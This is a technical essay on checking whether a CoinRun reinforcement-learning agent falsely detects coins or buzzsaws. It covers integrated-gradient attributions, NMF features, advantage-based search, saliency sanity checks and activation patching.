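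coin: ∫₀¹ (0.1 + 0.2α) dα = 0.2

wall: ∫₀¹ 0.2α dα = 0.1

The attributions add up to 0.3, as they should. Multiplying each activation by its final gradient would have attributed 0.3 to the coin and 0.2 to the wall, for a total of 0.5, which is 0.2 too high.

A real network is too complicated to integrate exactly, so Hilton and colleagues averaged the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The average of these values is 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the attributions are 0.21 for the coin and 0.11 for the wall. They total 0.32, which is about 7% too high. Using the midpoints 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 would give the exact answer here with the same amount of computing. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 gradient calculations as the usual range, so ten is a fairly coarse approximation. Users can check the error by comparing the sum of the attributions with *V*(*x*) − *F*(0).

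Removing the coin response (setting *c* = 0) would lower the value by 0.3, to 0.5, even though the response's attribution is only 0.2, because removal also eliminates the term that depends on both features. Claims about what would happen without a response therefore need to be tested with interventions, which a later section covers.

#### How much of the answer is a convention

In the example, the coin and the wall each received half of their joint contribution, but this equal split is not mathematically required. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness also holds for other paths, which can divide the contribution differently. If the coin response grew to full strength before the wall response began to grow, the coin would get 0.1 and the wall 0.2. In the opposite order, the coin would get all 0.3.

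Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path as the only one that always treats two interchangeable inputs alike. They also discussed an alternative method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while averaging over orders gives each input half. They conceded that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. Their paper offers new sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients, but a reader would still have to accept those conditions.

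This limits what we can conclude from attribution about the coin case. If the later layers reacted to the combination of a coin-like shape and a wall, the share of attribution that the shape and the wall each received depends partly on the rule for dividing joint effects.

### From a value to a jump in value

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole output. In CoinRun, however, Hilton and colleagues found that the output at the baseline, *F*(0), was of the same order as the network's average value. Their attributions therefore divide up the difference between the current value and a fairly typical one, which is why they could describe positive attributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news".

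However, the coin case involves a jump between two frames, and the baseline is not the previous frame. If *F*(0) were 90%, an invented figure, the attributions would add up to 8 points in the coin frame and 5 in the frame before it, so most of the coin frame's total would have been present before the jump.

Subtracting one frame's attributions from the next doesn't quite solve this. In the worked example, suppose the first frame has a wall and no coin response (*c* = 0, *w* = 1), and a coin response appears in the second (*c* = *w* = 1). The value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both features get zero attribution in the first frame, and in the second the coin gets 0.2 and the wall 0.1. The subtraction gives the wall a third of the rise, although the wall's activation has not changed.

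A better approach would be to start the path at the previous frame's activations. This is a suggestion derived from the method, and Hilton and colleagues do not report trying it, though their general definition allows any starting point. If *a*₀ is the list of activations in the previous frame and *a*₁ the list in the current one, the attribution of the jump is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(*a*₀ + α(*a*₁ − *a*₀)) dα

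and its entries add up to *F*(*a*₁) − *F*(*a*₀), which is exactly the change in value. In the example, *w* stays at 1 along the whole path, so the coin's gradient is always 0.3. The coin gets 0.3 and the wall gets nothing.

The result would be messier in real play because the scenery shifts as the character moves. A wall that moves across the grid stops activating one position and starts activating another, so it would produce a negative entry beside a positive one. Summing each feature's entries over nearby positions should cancel most of these pairs. Repeating the calculation with the following frame as the starting point would check the result, since the value returned to normal one timestep later and the same feature should explain both changes.

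### Turning channels into named features

The attributions for one frame are still about 33,000 numbers, so Hilton and colleagues used NMF to reduce them to a few features. They sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and arranged the results in a table, with a row for every position in every observation and a column for each of the 32 channels. NMF approximates such a table, *X*, as a product of two smaller ones:

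*X* ≈ *SD*

Each row of *D* is a direction (a weighting of the 32 channels), and *S* gives how strongly each direction is present in each row of *X*. All the numbers in *S* and *D* are zero or positive. The method does not use where in the image a row came from, so a coin on the right and the white velocity square in the top left can be assigned to the same direction.

Hilton and colleagues first applied NMF to activations, but found that it worked better on value function attributions. A channel may respond strongly to the edge of the screen without affecting the value at all. Its activations are then large but its attributions are tiny, so NMF on attributions tends to leave it out and keep the features that affect the output. When they limited NMF to four directions, these corresponded to a buzzsaw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and an agent or enemy moving right.

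Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow. The researchers therefore split the table into two, one with the positive parts and one with the sizes of the negative parts, and stacked them. If the coin channel has an attribution of +0.02 at some position and the buzzsaw channel −0.05, that position becomes two rows:

| | Coin channel | Buzzsaw channel |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part | 0.02 | 0 |
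| Negative part | 0 | 0.05 |

Stacking the positive and negative halves doubles the number of rows and keeps the columns the same, so one direction can represent a feature whether it raises or lowers the value. Hilton and colleagues could also have placed the halves side by side, with 64 columns. A direction might then have combined positive attributions from one channel with negative attributions from another, which would have been harder to name.

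The names come from dataset examples, the image patches that activate each direction most. The researchers had also tried to generate an image for each direction by adjusting random noise until it strongly activated that direction. This method works well for classifiers trained on photographs, but for CoinRun it produced only clouds of colour, even after they retrained the network with more varied drawings and added noise to the images. They attribute the failure to the same pixel shortcuts that may explain the false detections.

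Labels based on real frames can miss false detections, because a typical false response may be weaker than a true one. If a curve regularly produced half the response of a coin, it would never appear among the examples, and the label would still be just "coin". Some directions were also hard to name. Of the 16 that Hilton and colleagues derived from activations, two are labeled "left end of platform" and another is labeled "left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

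### Reading the coin case

The display shows the observation with coloured patches over it. Each colour stands for one feature, and separate views show positive and negative attributions. Hilton and colleagues smoothed each patch over nearby positions so that its area indicates its strength. A timeline lets the user step through the recorded play and see the value, the action probabilities and the chosen action at each timestep.

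Someone examining the coin case would start at the timestep where the value reaches 98% and look at the positive view, because the value rose. The colour and position of the patches show which features contributed and where. From these, Hilton and colleagues identified the coin feature at the curve beside the wall. Position matters because a patch of the same colour in the top left corner would indicate speed, not a coin. The next step is to look at the same place in the observation, preferably at the game's full resolution, where a person can tell that the shape is scenery.

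Finally, the user can compare the frame with the ones just before and after it. If the coin patch appears and disappears with the rise, the patch is a good candidate for the cause. If it was there all along, something else must have changed. This comparison is necessary because the display uses the zero baseline and so doesn't explain the rise directly.

The display therefore gives evidence for all four conditions in the definition of a hallucinated feature. The dataset examples show what the feature normally responds to, the patch shows that it responded in this frame, and the observation shows that there was no coin. The evidence is weaker for the fourth condition, that the later layers used the response as they use a correct detection. A positive attribution shows that the response pushed the value in the same direction as a real coin usually does, but not how far the value would have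 fallen without the response.

### Signs, outliers and the residual

Hilton and colleagues report some attributions that they could not fully explain. In most frames, coins have positive attributions and enemies have negative ones. In one exception, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

Their best guess is that this happens when objects usually appear together. In their toy example, the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give 2%, so training does little to favor one over the other, but in the second case the wall has a negative attribution even though reaching it is good for the agent.

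A false detection would expose this difference. Suppose a wall is already in view and a piece of scenery sets off the coin feature. The value would rise by 1% in the first network and by 3% in the second, although both networks respond identically to a real end of level. The size of a false jump may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice that ordinary levels never test. The numbers in the toy example are made up, so the match with the three-point rise in the real coin case is a coincidence.

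Langosco and colleagues also had trouble interpreting the signs of attributions in their own CoinRun agent, where buzzsaws sometimes seemed to have a positive influence on the value. They used plain gradients with respect to the pixels, so the problem is not specific to integrated gradients or to layer 2b. They therefore used only the size of each attribution, which showed that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. Size was enough for their purpose, but identifying a hallucination also requires knowing the direction of the effect.

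Frames with extreme outputs, such as the buzzsaw frame, are even harder to interpret. Most features in that frame had both large positive and large negative attributions. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation, and suggest the features may interact in more complicated ways than usual. Large attributions of opposite sign make it difficult to single out a cause. For example, contributions of +20 and −29 points would add up to −9, but so would many other combinations, and a modest error in one large term could change which feature seems to matter most.

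In such frames, a significant part of the attribution often also lies outside the directions that NMF found. The display shows this part as an extra feature called the "residual". The researchers can locate its influence on the value, but they have no label for it. They suggest that the residual is large because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few strange frames among thousands hardly affect the directions.

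The conclusion that the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw is therefore less secure than the conclusion about the coin. It rests on comparing the character's patch with the real saw's in a frame where much else was happening. Starting the path at the previous frame would be especially useful here. If the real saw was already in view and its activations had hardly changed, it would receive little of the nine-point fall. If the buzzsaw feature at the character's position then received a large share, that would be much stronger evidence of the mistake than the larger patch in the existing display.

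### Agents that ignore the coin

A later study of CoinRun shows how the choice of feature directions can affect the conclusions. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, like Hilton's published model, usually ran past a moved coin to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that an agent trained in the same way took the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

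The value function and the policy followed different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The value was highest just before the wall, but the character went through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An accurate attribution of the value can therefore mislead readers about what the character will do next.

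In their online post about these experiments, jbkjr and Langosco also applied the tools of Hilton and colleagues to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. When they ran NMF on play from these levels, they no longer found one clear coin feature. Instead, several features had coins among their examples, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive and suggested that the network's detection of coins depends on context.

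In a comment on the post, Hilton objected that the researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the feature directions and to calculate the attributions. The original coin direction might still have had some influence on the value, but too little for NMF to select it as one of the main directions. He suggested taking the directions from ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions in the altered ones. He also pointed out that the altered levels, which came from the Procgen edition, lacked the velocity squares that the published model had trained with, so the observations were less familiar to the network than the researchers had intended.

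Hilton noted that even with fixed directions, a lower attribution for the coin could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both. In the worked example, a coin beside a wall gets an attribution of 0.2. A coin on open ground (*c* = 1, *w* = 0) gets only 0.1, although the early layers detect it equally well. If they also responded half as strongly (*c* = 0.5), it would get 0.05. Researchers can't separate the two causes from the attribution alone, but they can do so by checking the activation, which is available for every frame.

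Keeping the feature directions from ordinary play is also a useful precaution when examining a suspected hallucination. Recalculating them from a few strange frames may replace the original coin direction with one that responds to both coins and curves, which would leave no clear standard for calling the response false. However, the original directions leave a larger residual in the strange frames, which most need explaining.

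## Searching recorded play for false detections

The attribution display shows attributions for one frame at a time, and studying every frame by hand would be tedious even for a few CoinRun levels. Hilton and colleagues therefore first filtered the recorded play by its advantage estimates.

An extreme estimate means either that something unexpected happened in the game or that the value function was wrong. The filter does not separate the two, so a person still has to look at each frame. But the filter's formula shows what trace a false detection should leave and which false detections leave hardly any.

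### The advantage estimate

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the estimate as a tool for training. It starts from the change in value between one timestep and the next:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at timestep *t*, *r*ₜ is the reward and γ is the discount factor. If the value function is accurate, δ is zero on average. If the character dies when its value is 95%, it gets no reward and has no future value, so δ is −0.95.

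The consequences of an action may take many timesteps to appear, so the estimate also includes later changes, with shrinking weights:

*Â*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. Hilton and colleagues used the same values as in training, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. With these values, each timestep's weight is about 5% smaller than the one before, so the weight halves roughly every 13 timesteps.

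### The trace of a one-frame error

Suppose that the value function is right everywhere except at timestep *t*, where it is too high by ε. This error changes two of the δ terms, lowering δₜ by ε and raising δₜ₋₁ by γε.

The estimate at timestep *t* contains only the first of these changes, so it falls by ε. An estimate *k* frames earlier contains both, and they nearly cancel:

(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹γε − (γλ)ᵏε = γ(1 − λ)(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ε

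One frame earlier, this comes to about 5% of ε, with the opposite sign to the change at timestep *t*. Later estimates do not change at all. For the two CoinRun cases, the formula gives:

| | Change in the estimate | Coin case (ε = +0.03) | Buzzsaw case (ε = −0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False frame | −ε | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| 1 frame earlier | +0.050ε | +0.0015 | −0.0045 |
| 10 frames earlier | +0.031ε | +0.0009 | −0.0028 |

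The signs of the estimates may look backwards. A falsely detected coin produces a low estimate because the value drops again in the next frame, as it would after a small mistake. A falsely detected buzzsaw produces a high estimate because the value recovers, as if an ordinary action had avoided the danger.

A real event makes the estimates build up over dozens of frames, whereas a one-frame error stands alone among ordinary estimates. If the value changes by some amount and stays at the new level, the estimate one frame earlier contains 95% of that amount, with the same sign, and the estimate ten frames earlier still contains 59%. Anyone repeating the search could use this difference to sort the candidates before opening the display.

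Errors as small as the coin case, at least, would have to be separated from the effects of real deaths. If the character dies without warning at a value of 95%, the estimates for that frame and the 66 before it are all lower than −0.03. The network fails about one level in 200, so 10,000 levels could contain more than 3,000 frames that rank below the coin case from such deaths alone. In practice the value often falls before a death, which would reduce the number. The buzzsaw case is easier to find, because high estimates are harder to produce. When the value is already 95%, it can rise by only about five points, so an estimate of +0.09 would normally require the character to have been in real danger first.

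A simpler filter for this kind of error would subtract from each value the average of its two neighbours. This gives +0.03 for the coin case and −0.09 for the buzzsaw case. An unexpected death affects only the end of the recording. The filter would be poor at finding errors that last longer.

### What the filter misses and what it flags by mistake

Suppose a piece of scenery stays in view for 100 frames and raises the value by ε throughout. The estimate rises by almost ε just before the error begins and falls by ε in the error's last frame. Fifty frames before the end, the change is only about 9% of ε. Someone looking at the middle of this stretch would have little reason to suspect an error, though the false detection would be as strong there as at the edges.

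An error that lasts for the whole level causes no jump at the start. It shows up only around the end, when the agent gets the reward or fails to, and there it is hard to separate from the effect of the outcome itself. Detecting that a 98% chance was really 95% requires comparing many values with many outcomes.

Changing λ helps somewhat. With λ = 1, all the intermediate values cancel and the estimate is the discounted reward that followed minus *V*(*s*ₜ). A long error then lowers the estimate by ε in every frame it affects. Schulman and colleagues show that this version introduces no bias of its own even if the value function is inaccurate, but it has high variance because each estimate depends on chance events throughout the rest of the level. With λ = 0, only δₜ remains, which varies less and shows clearly where an error starts and ends. A search could use both settings, since they use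 the same recorded values and rewards.

The filter also depends on the false detection changing the value estimate. If a false buzzsaw response only makes a jump more likely, the advantage estimate won't stand out unless the jump turns out unusually well or badly, and even then it will look like any other lucky or unlucky action. Searching for sudden changes in the action probabilities instead would flag many correct decisions, because a good policy also changes abruptly when the character reaches the edge of a platform.

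Unlucky actions also make the original filter less reliable. When the program draws an improbable and harmful action, the estimate is very low even if the value was exactly right. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues examined, pressing "down" to delay a jump made the character step off a box onto an enemy. In another, the platform the character needed to land on had moved below the visible part of the level. Both are real failures, but neither involves an object that was not there.

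### Checking responses against a list of objects

A researcher can also start with the feature, recording every frame in which the coin feature responds and checking whether the game drew a coin there. This can find false responses of any duration, including those that affect neither the value nor the policy. It requires a reliable list of the objects in each frame.

Such a list should be fairly easy to produce for CoinRun, because the program places all the objects itself. Cobbe and colleagues also made the generator deterministic, so researchers can use the seed to rebuild any level where they found a suspicious frame.

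Atari games are more difficult because their source code is not openly available. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides object lists for more than 40 of them. One method finds objects in the picture by their fixed colours and usual places. The other reads the console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster on average. To decode the bytes, the researchers tracked objects on the screen while people and agents played, then looked for bytes that changed with an object's position. They also altered bytes and watched how the picture changed.

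The memory list keeps objects that are not visible on the screen, such as *Ms. Pac-Man* ghosts that have blinked off and objects covered by others. The picture list leaves these out, so a search for hallucinations should use it when the network has no memory. However, many Atari agents receive the last four frames together. For those agents, an object should count as absent only if it is visible in none of the four.

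The search also needs a rule for how close an object must be to a response to count as its cause. Delfosse and colleagues counted two detections as the same object if their centres were within five pixels. That would be too strict for layer 2b of the CoinRun network, because the sizes of its filters and pooling steps mean that each position draws on a patch of the image 24 pixels wide. A response some distance from a coin may still be a response to that coin. A cautious search would call a response false only if no part of a coin falls in its patch.

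*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) already combines object lists with saliency maps, though for a different purpose. It adds up the saliency on each object's pixels to see what agents rely on. In *Breakout*, about 60% of the saliency came to fall on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO or A2C. Changing the bricks' colour ruined the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but hardly affected the others. The method uses only frames in which every object under study is present and none overlap. This keeps the measurements comparable, but it excludes every frame in which a network could detect one of those objects when it is absent.

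The opposite choice would be to remove a type of object from the game altogether, so that any response to it must be false. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable tools, which overwrite memory as the game runs. It includes 50 variations on 16 games, among them *Donkey Kong* without barrels and *Kangaroo* without its monkeys and falling coconuts. The average score of PPO agents fell from 3,480 to 0 in *Donkey Kong* and from 1,838 to 0 in *Kangaroo*, while people did far better than in the original games.

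Delfosse and colleagues think the agents had never learned to reach the end of the level, because training had not rewarded them for doing so. Agents trained without barrels also scored 0, so the scores do not show that the agents were still dodging imaginary barrels. To find hallucinations, someone would have to record a barrel feature while the altered game runs and see whether it responds. This would measure how often hallucinations occur in a game without barrels, which may differ from how often they occur in normal play.

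### Generating states that produce extreme outputs

Recorded play contains only situations that the agent reached. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generated new ones. They trained a network on 10,000 frames of an agent's play to compress each frame into 100 numbers and redraw it from them. They then adjusted the numbers until the redrawn frame pushed the agent's outputs towards a chosen extreme, such as a very low expected reward or a strong preference for braking.

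Rupprecht and colleagues found several faults this way. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, they searched for states in which the agent gave a chosen action a high value. Many of the pictures showed the oxygen nearly gone, whichever action they had chosen, although only going up makes sense then. When they ran the agent, suffocation was its main cause of death. In a driving simulator, they trained an agent among careful pedestrians and generated states in which it expected a low reward. The pictures showed cars and traffic lights but never a person about to be hit. When they moved the agent to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

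These are failures to respond to something that matters. The result closest to a hallucination came from another driving agent. Most states generated for braking showed cars or people, but one showed an empty road with no obstacle to brake for.

There are two reasons not to count this as a hallucinated feature. The agent received eight frames at a time, each with depth and greyscale images, but the published picture shows only the object labels from the first frame, so something may have appeared in the other seven. Training also rewarded the drawing network for pictures that produce the same outputs from the agent as the originals, so a drawn road could look empty to a person and still contain faint traces of a pedestrian that the agent's network detects. The drawings are not always faithful. An agent playing *Q\*bert* scored 31 on average from redrawn frames and 64 from real ones, though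 in *Pong* it scored 14 with both.

To target false detections more directly, a researcher could use the technique to maximise the coin feature's response instead of the value, and keep only pictures without a visible coin. The researcher could then recreate each scene in the game with the game's own drawings. This search might find errors that occur once in a million frames of ordinary play, but it cannot show how common they are because it selects for extremes.

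### Estimating a false-detection rate

No published study appears to report a false-detection rate for object features inside an agent that maps images directly to actions. The closest figures are for separate object detectors that pass their results to an agent, and those figures vary widely.

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested a detector that compares the screen with stored pictures of each object. It reported no false positives, only missed objects, on 100 hand-labelled images from each of five Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017) used a general-purpose neural detector, and 68.3% of that detector's errors were false positives.

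Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, counted detections that matched no real object, as well as objects given the wrong name. In *Skiing*, their detector labelled many trees as the player. It was most accurate in *Boxing*, yet one type of agent scored 65.0 with the detector and 93.0 with a correct object list. Even a fairly accurate detector can therefore lower an agent's score considerably, by an amount that could not have been predicted from the error rate alone.

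Studies that look inside trained agents usually don't report false alarms separately. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) trained probes to read game variables from a PPO agent's features, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained similar probes for each square of the puzzle game *Sokoban*. Both report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number. A probe is also a separate classifier, so a false alarm may be the probe's error rather than the agent's.

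*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer because it measures the precision of individual features, the share of a feature's responses that occur when the matching concept applies. The remaining responses are false. However, the concepts are things like which shape or bucket the agent selected, so a false response doesn't mean that the agent detected an object that wasn't in the image.

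For CoinRun, a rate could be measured as follows:

1. Take the coin direction from ordinary play and set a threshold for "responds", for example the strength that 95% of real coins reach. Set aside the levels used for this.
2. Run the agent on new random seeds and draw one frame at random from each level. Neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate evidence. Weight each frame by the length of its level, or short levels will count too much.
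3. Use the object list to record whether a coin is visible, and ignore responses to the velocity square.
4. Sort the frames into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.
5. Test each false alarm to see whether the later layers used it as they use a real coin, which takes the interventions in the next section.

With 10,000 levels of equal length, the result might look like this. The numbers are invented:

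| | Coin visible | No coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| Feature responds | 950 hits | 18 false alarms |
| Feature does not respond | 50 misses | 8,982 correct rejections |

The false-alarm rate is 0.2%, or 18 of the 9,000 frames without a coin. The share of responses that are false is about 1.9%, or 18 of 968. These two figures are easy to confuse, and the second depends heavily on how often coins are in view.

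Suppose that the later layers used six of the 18 as coin detections. Only those six would meet the full definition of a hallucinated feature, a rate of one in 1,500 coinless frames. If a typical level had 150 such frames, a hallucinated coin would occur about once every ten levels. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the count runs from about two to 13, so the true rate could be less than half the estimate or more than double it.

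Finding no false detections would still put an upper bound on their rate. If 9,000 coinless frames, each from a different level, contained none, one could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 3,000. Showing that it was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such frames. Hilton and colleagues ran 10,000 levels for each of their failure tests, so a sample of 9,000 is easily feasible for a game this small.

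## Testing whether a suspected hallucination is real

A false alarm in such a search is only a suspected hallucination, because it can have other explanations, which need different tests. The attribution may be an artefact, something else in the image may have changed the value, or the image may have been too ambiguous for the network to classify reliably.

### Claims drawn from saliency maps

An attribution is an artefact when the coloured patch reflects the attribution method or the picture rather than how the network computed its output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers had checked for this. In 90 papers on reinforcement learning, they found 46 claims about agents, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed what it had learned.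 Only three claims (7%) had further evidence. One had more saliency maps from other runs of the game, and two had experiments in which the researchers changed the picture.

Atrey and colleagues did not test the 46 claims, so the 7% is not the share that proved true, and the other 43 may be true or false. They instead tested three hypotheses they had formed by watching saliency maps of agents playing *Breakout* and *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher change the state of the game and then draws the new picture.

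In *Breakout*, the saliency maps were bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. Its saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Shifting the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

In *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. To test this, the researchers reset the score to zero at irregular intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency barely changed. The changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and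 0.27.

The remaining hypothesis was that the *Amidar* agent had learned to notice nearby enemies. For one of the five enemies, saliency tended to be slightly higher when the enemy was closer during ordinary play (a correlation of −0.28 with distance). When the researchers changed that enemy's distance themselves, the correlation was −0.03.

None of the three hypotheses held up in the form the maps had suggested, and Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring but not for explaining. This is a fair criticism of how people interpreted the maps, but it is less clear that the maps themselves were wrong. A network may respond to a tunnel on the right and ignore the same tunnel on the left, in which case the map was correct for the original frame and the general claim about tunnels was wrong. A claim of hallucination concerns one frame, so it avoids this overgeneralization,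 though it still depends on a person's interpretation of a coloured patch.

One claim in the survey, that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, describes something very close to a hallucination. Atrey and colleagues cite it as a claim that nobody could falsify, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against a misunderstanding. They are right if a saliency map is the only evidence available. But if a hidden layer contains an enemy feature, a researcher can check whether that feature responded to the diver and whether the output changed as it does for real enemies.

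They recommend stating such claims as a chain from what is salient, to what the agent has learned to represent, to what it does. Each link can then be shown false separately. For the coin case, the chain would be that the curve has a large attribution, layer 2b responds to it as it would to a coin, and this response raises the value by three points.

### Sanity checks on attribution methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any attribution method should pass. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, working from the output back to the input. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised those labels, then compares the two networks' maps.

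In tests on image classifiers, plain gradients passed and guided backpropagation failed. Integrated gradients, the method behind the CoinRun display, gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions, positive or negative, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

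Integrated gradients multiplies each input by an average gradient, so the input's shape appears in the result whatever the gradients are. In CoinRun, the activations of layer 2b take the place of the input. If someone randomised only the layers after 2b, the coin feature would still respond to the yellow-brown curve, and the display would still show a coin-coloured patch there. By symmetry, the patch would appear in the positive view for about half of the random draws. The patch's position therefore shows that the feature responded, but it is weak evidence of whether the later layers used the response. The sign is more informative, especially if real coins get positive attributions consistently across frames.

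Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps should keep some similarity after randomisation. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, no set of later weights can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark every time. They also show that noise does very well on the test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but beat integrated gradients when they blurred the regions each method had marked and measured the effect on the output.

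Researchers have since revised the test and now expect less of it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased comparison of maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the original procedure without the similarity score that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

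A comparison with random weights can still show how much an attribution depends on training. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Disturbing the stop with the largest attribution changed the decision in roughly half of all steps. In one type of network, though, this happened only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, so part of the stop's apparent importance came from the architecture. The study also found that integrated gradients and two other methods predicted these changes about equally well but highlighted different kinds of input. Two attributions can therefore pass the same test and still suggest different explanations of how an agent responded to a frame.

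### Does newer work change the verdict?

Beylier and colleagues argue that saliency maps become more trustworthy when researchers measure them per object, compare them across controlled conditions and throughout training, repeat them with other methods, and combine them with tests of behaviour. They take a milder position than Atrey and colleagues, but they still rely on experiments to establish what the agent uses.

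*FlyHack* (2026) tested integrated gradients on a model of vision with wiring based on a map of real neurons. It compared the attributions with the results of changing every connection, one at a time. The important connections ranked highly whichever baseline the researchers used, but the sizes of the attributions were meaningful only for the change that the baseline represented. An attribution that starts from zero activations estimates the effect of reducing connections to zero, not the effect of replacing them with something else. The same limit applies to the CoinRun display, which also starts from zero.

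Signs look less reliable in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compared attributions for 116 hidden features with the effects of strengthening or weakening each feature directly. The attributions modestly predicted the size of the effects, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but did not predict their direction. These results are averages over many inputs for a different kind of model, so they do not show that the signs in the coin frame are wrong, but they make it unsafe to treat a positive patch as proof that the response raised the value.

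Attributions are hard to check partly because nobody knows the true explanation of a trained network's output. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program that is exact to the bit and lets researchers calculate gradients. Its screens and memory matched a reference emulator on all 64 games they tried. Every step from joystick to screen is known, so researchers can now test an attribution method on a complicated system with a known answer. However, the console is not a trained agent, and a method that explains it correctly could still fail on a network like the one trained on CoinRun.

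### Changing one activation

The most direct test for an artefact is activation patching, which means changing the activation in question and recomputing the value. In the coin frame, a researcher would reduce the coin feature at the curve to its level in the previous frame and leave the rest of layer 2b unchanged. If the false coin response caused the rise, the value should drop from 98% to about 95%. If it stays at 98%, the spot in the display was misleading.

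A useful reverse test is to add the same coin response at the same place in the previous frame, which should raise that frame's value from 95% to about 98%. The results of the two tests can differ if either of two features is enough to cause the rise, because adding one then raises the value but removing only one has no effect. They can also differ if the coin response raises the value only in combination with a wall.

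Reducing the feature far below its value in any real frame may push the later layers into a state outside their normal range, where their output is hard to interpret. The feature's value in the previous frame is therefore a better reference than zero. Studies of robot policies use a coarser form of the test that masks whole pathways.

Patching would be most useful for the buzzsaw case, where most features had both large positive and large negative attributions. A researcher could patch the buzzsaw feature at the character and at the real saw separately and see which change restored the 94%. Hilton and colleagues do not report patching either frame.

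### Paired edits to the image

Activation patching can show that the coin response raised the value without showing what in the picture triggered that response. To find the trigger, the researcher can edit one thing in the frame and record the value and the coin feature's activation before and after the edit.

For the coin case, the main possibilities are that the network took the curve for a coin on its own, that it did so only because of the wall, or that the curve had nothing to do with the rise. These are the values they lead one to expect:

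| Edit | Curve taken for a coin anywhere | Curve taken for a coin only beside a wall | Wall or something else raised the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the curve to match the scenery | About 95% | About 95% | 98% |
| Move the curve away from the wall | 98% | About 95% | 98% |
| Put a real coin in place of the curve | About 98%, with the coin feature already active | About 98%, with the coin feature already active | 98% or higher, with the coin feature newly active |

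Recolouring the curve tests whether it affected the value, and moving it tests whether the wall was also needed. A real coin in the same spot gives a comparison, because if the network mistook the curve for a coin, both should affect the value by about the same amount. If the real coin left the value at 95% while the curve raised it to 98%, the curve must have raised it in some way other than being mistaken for a coin.

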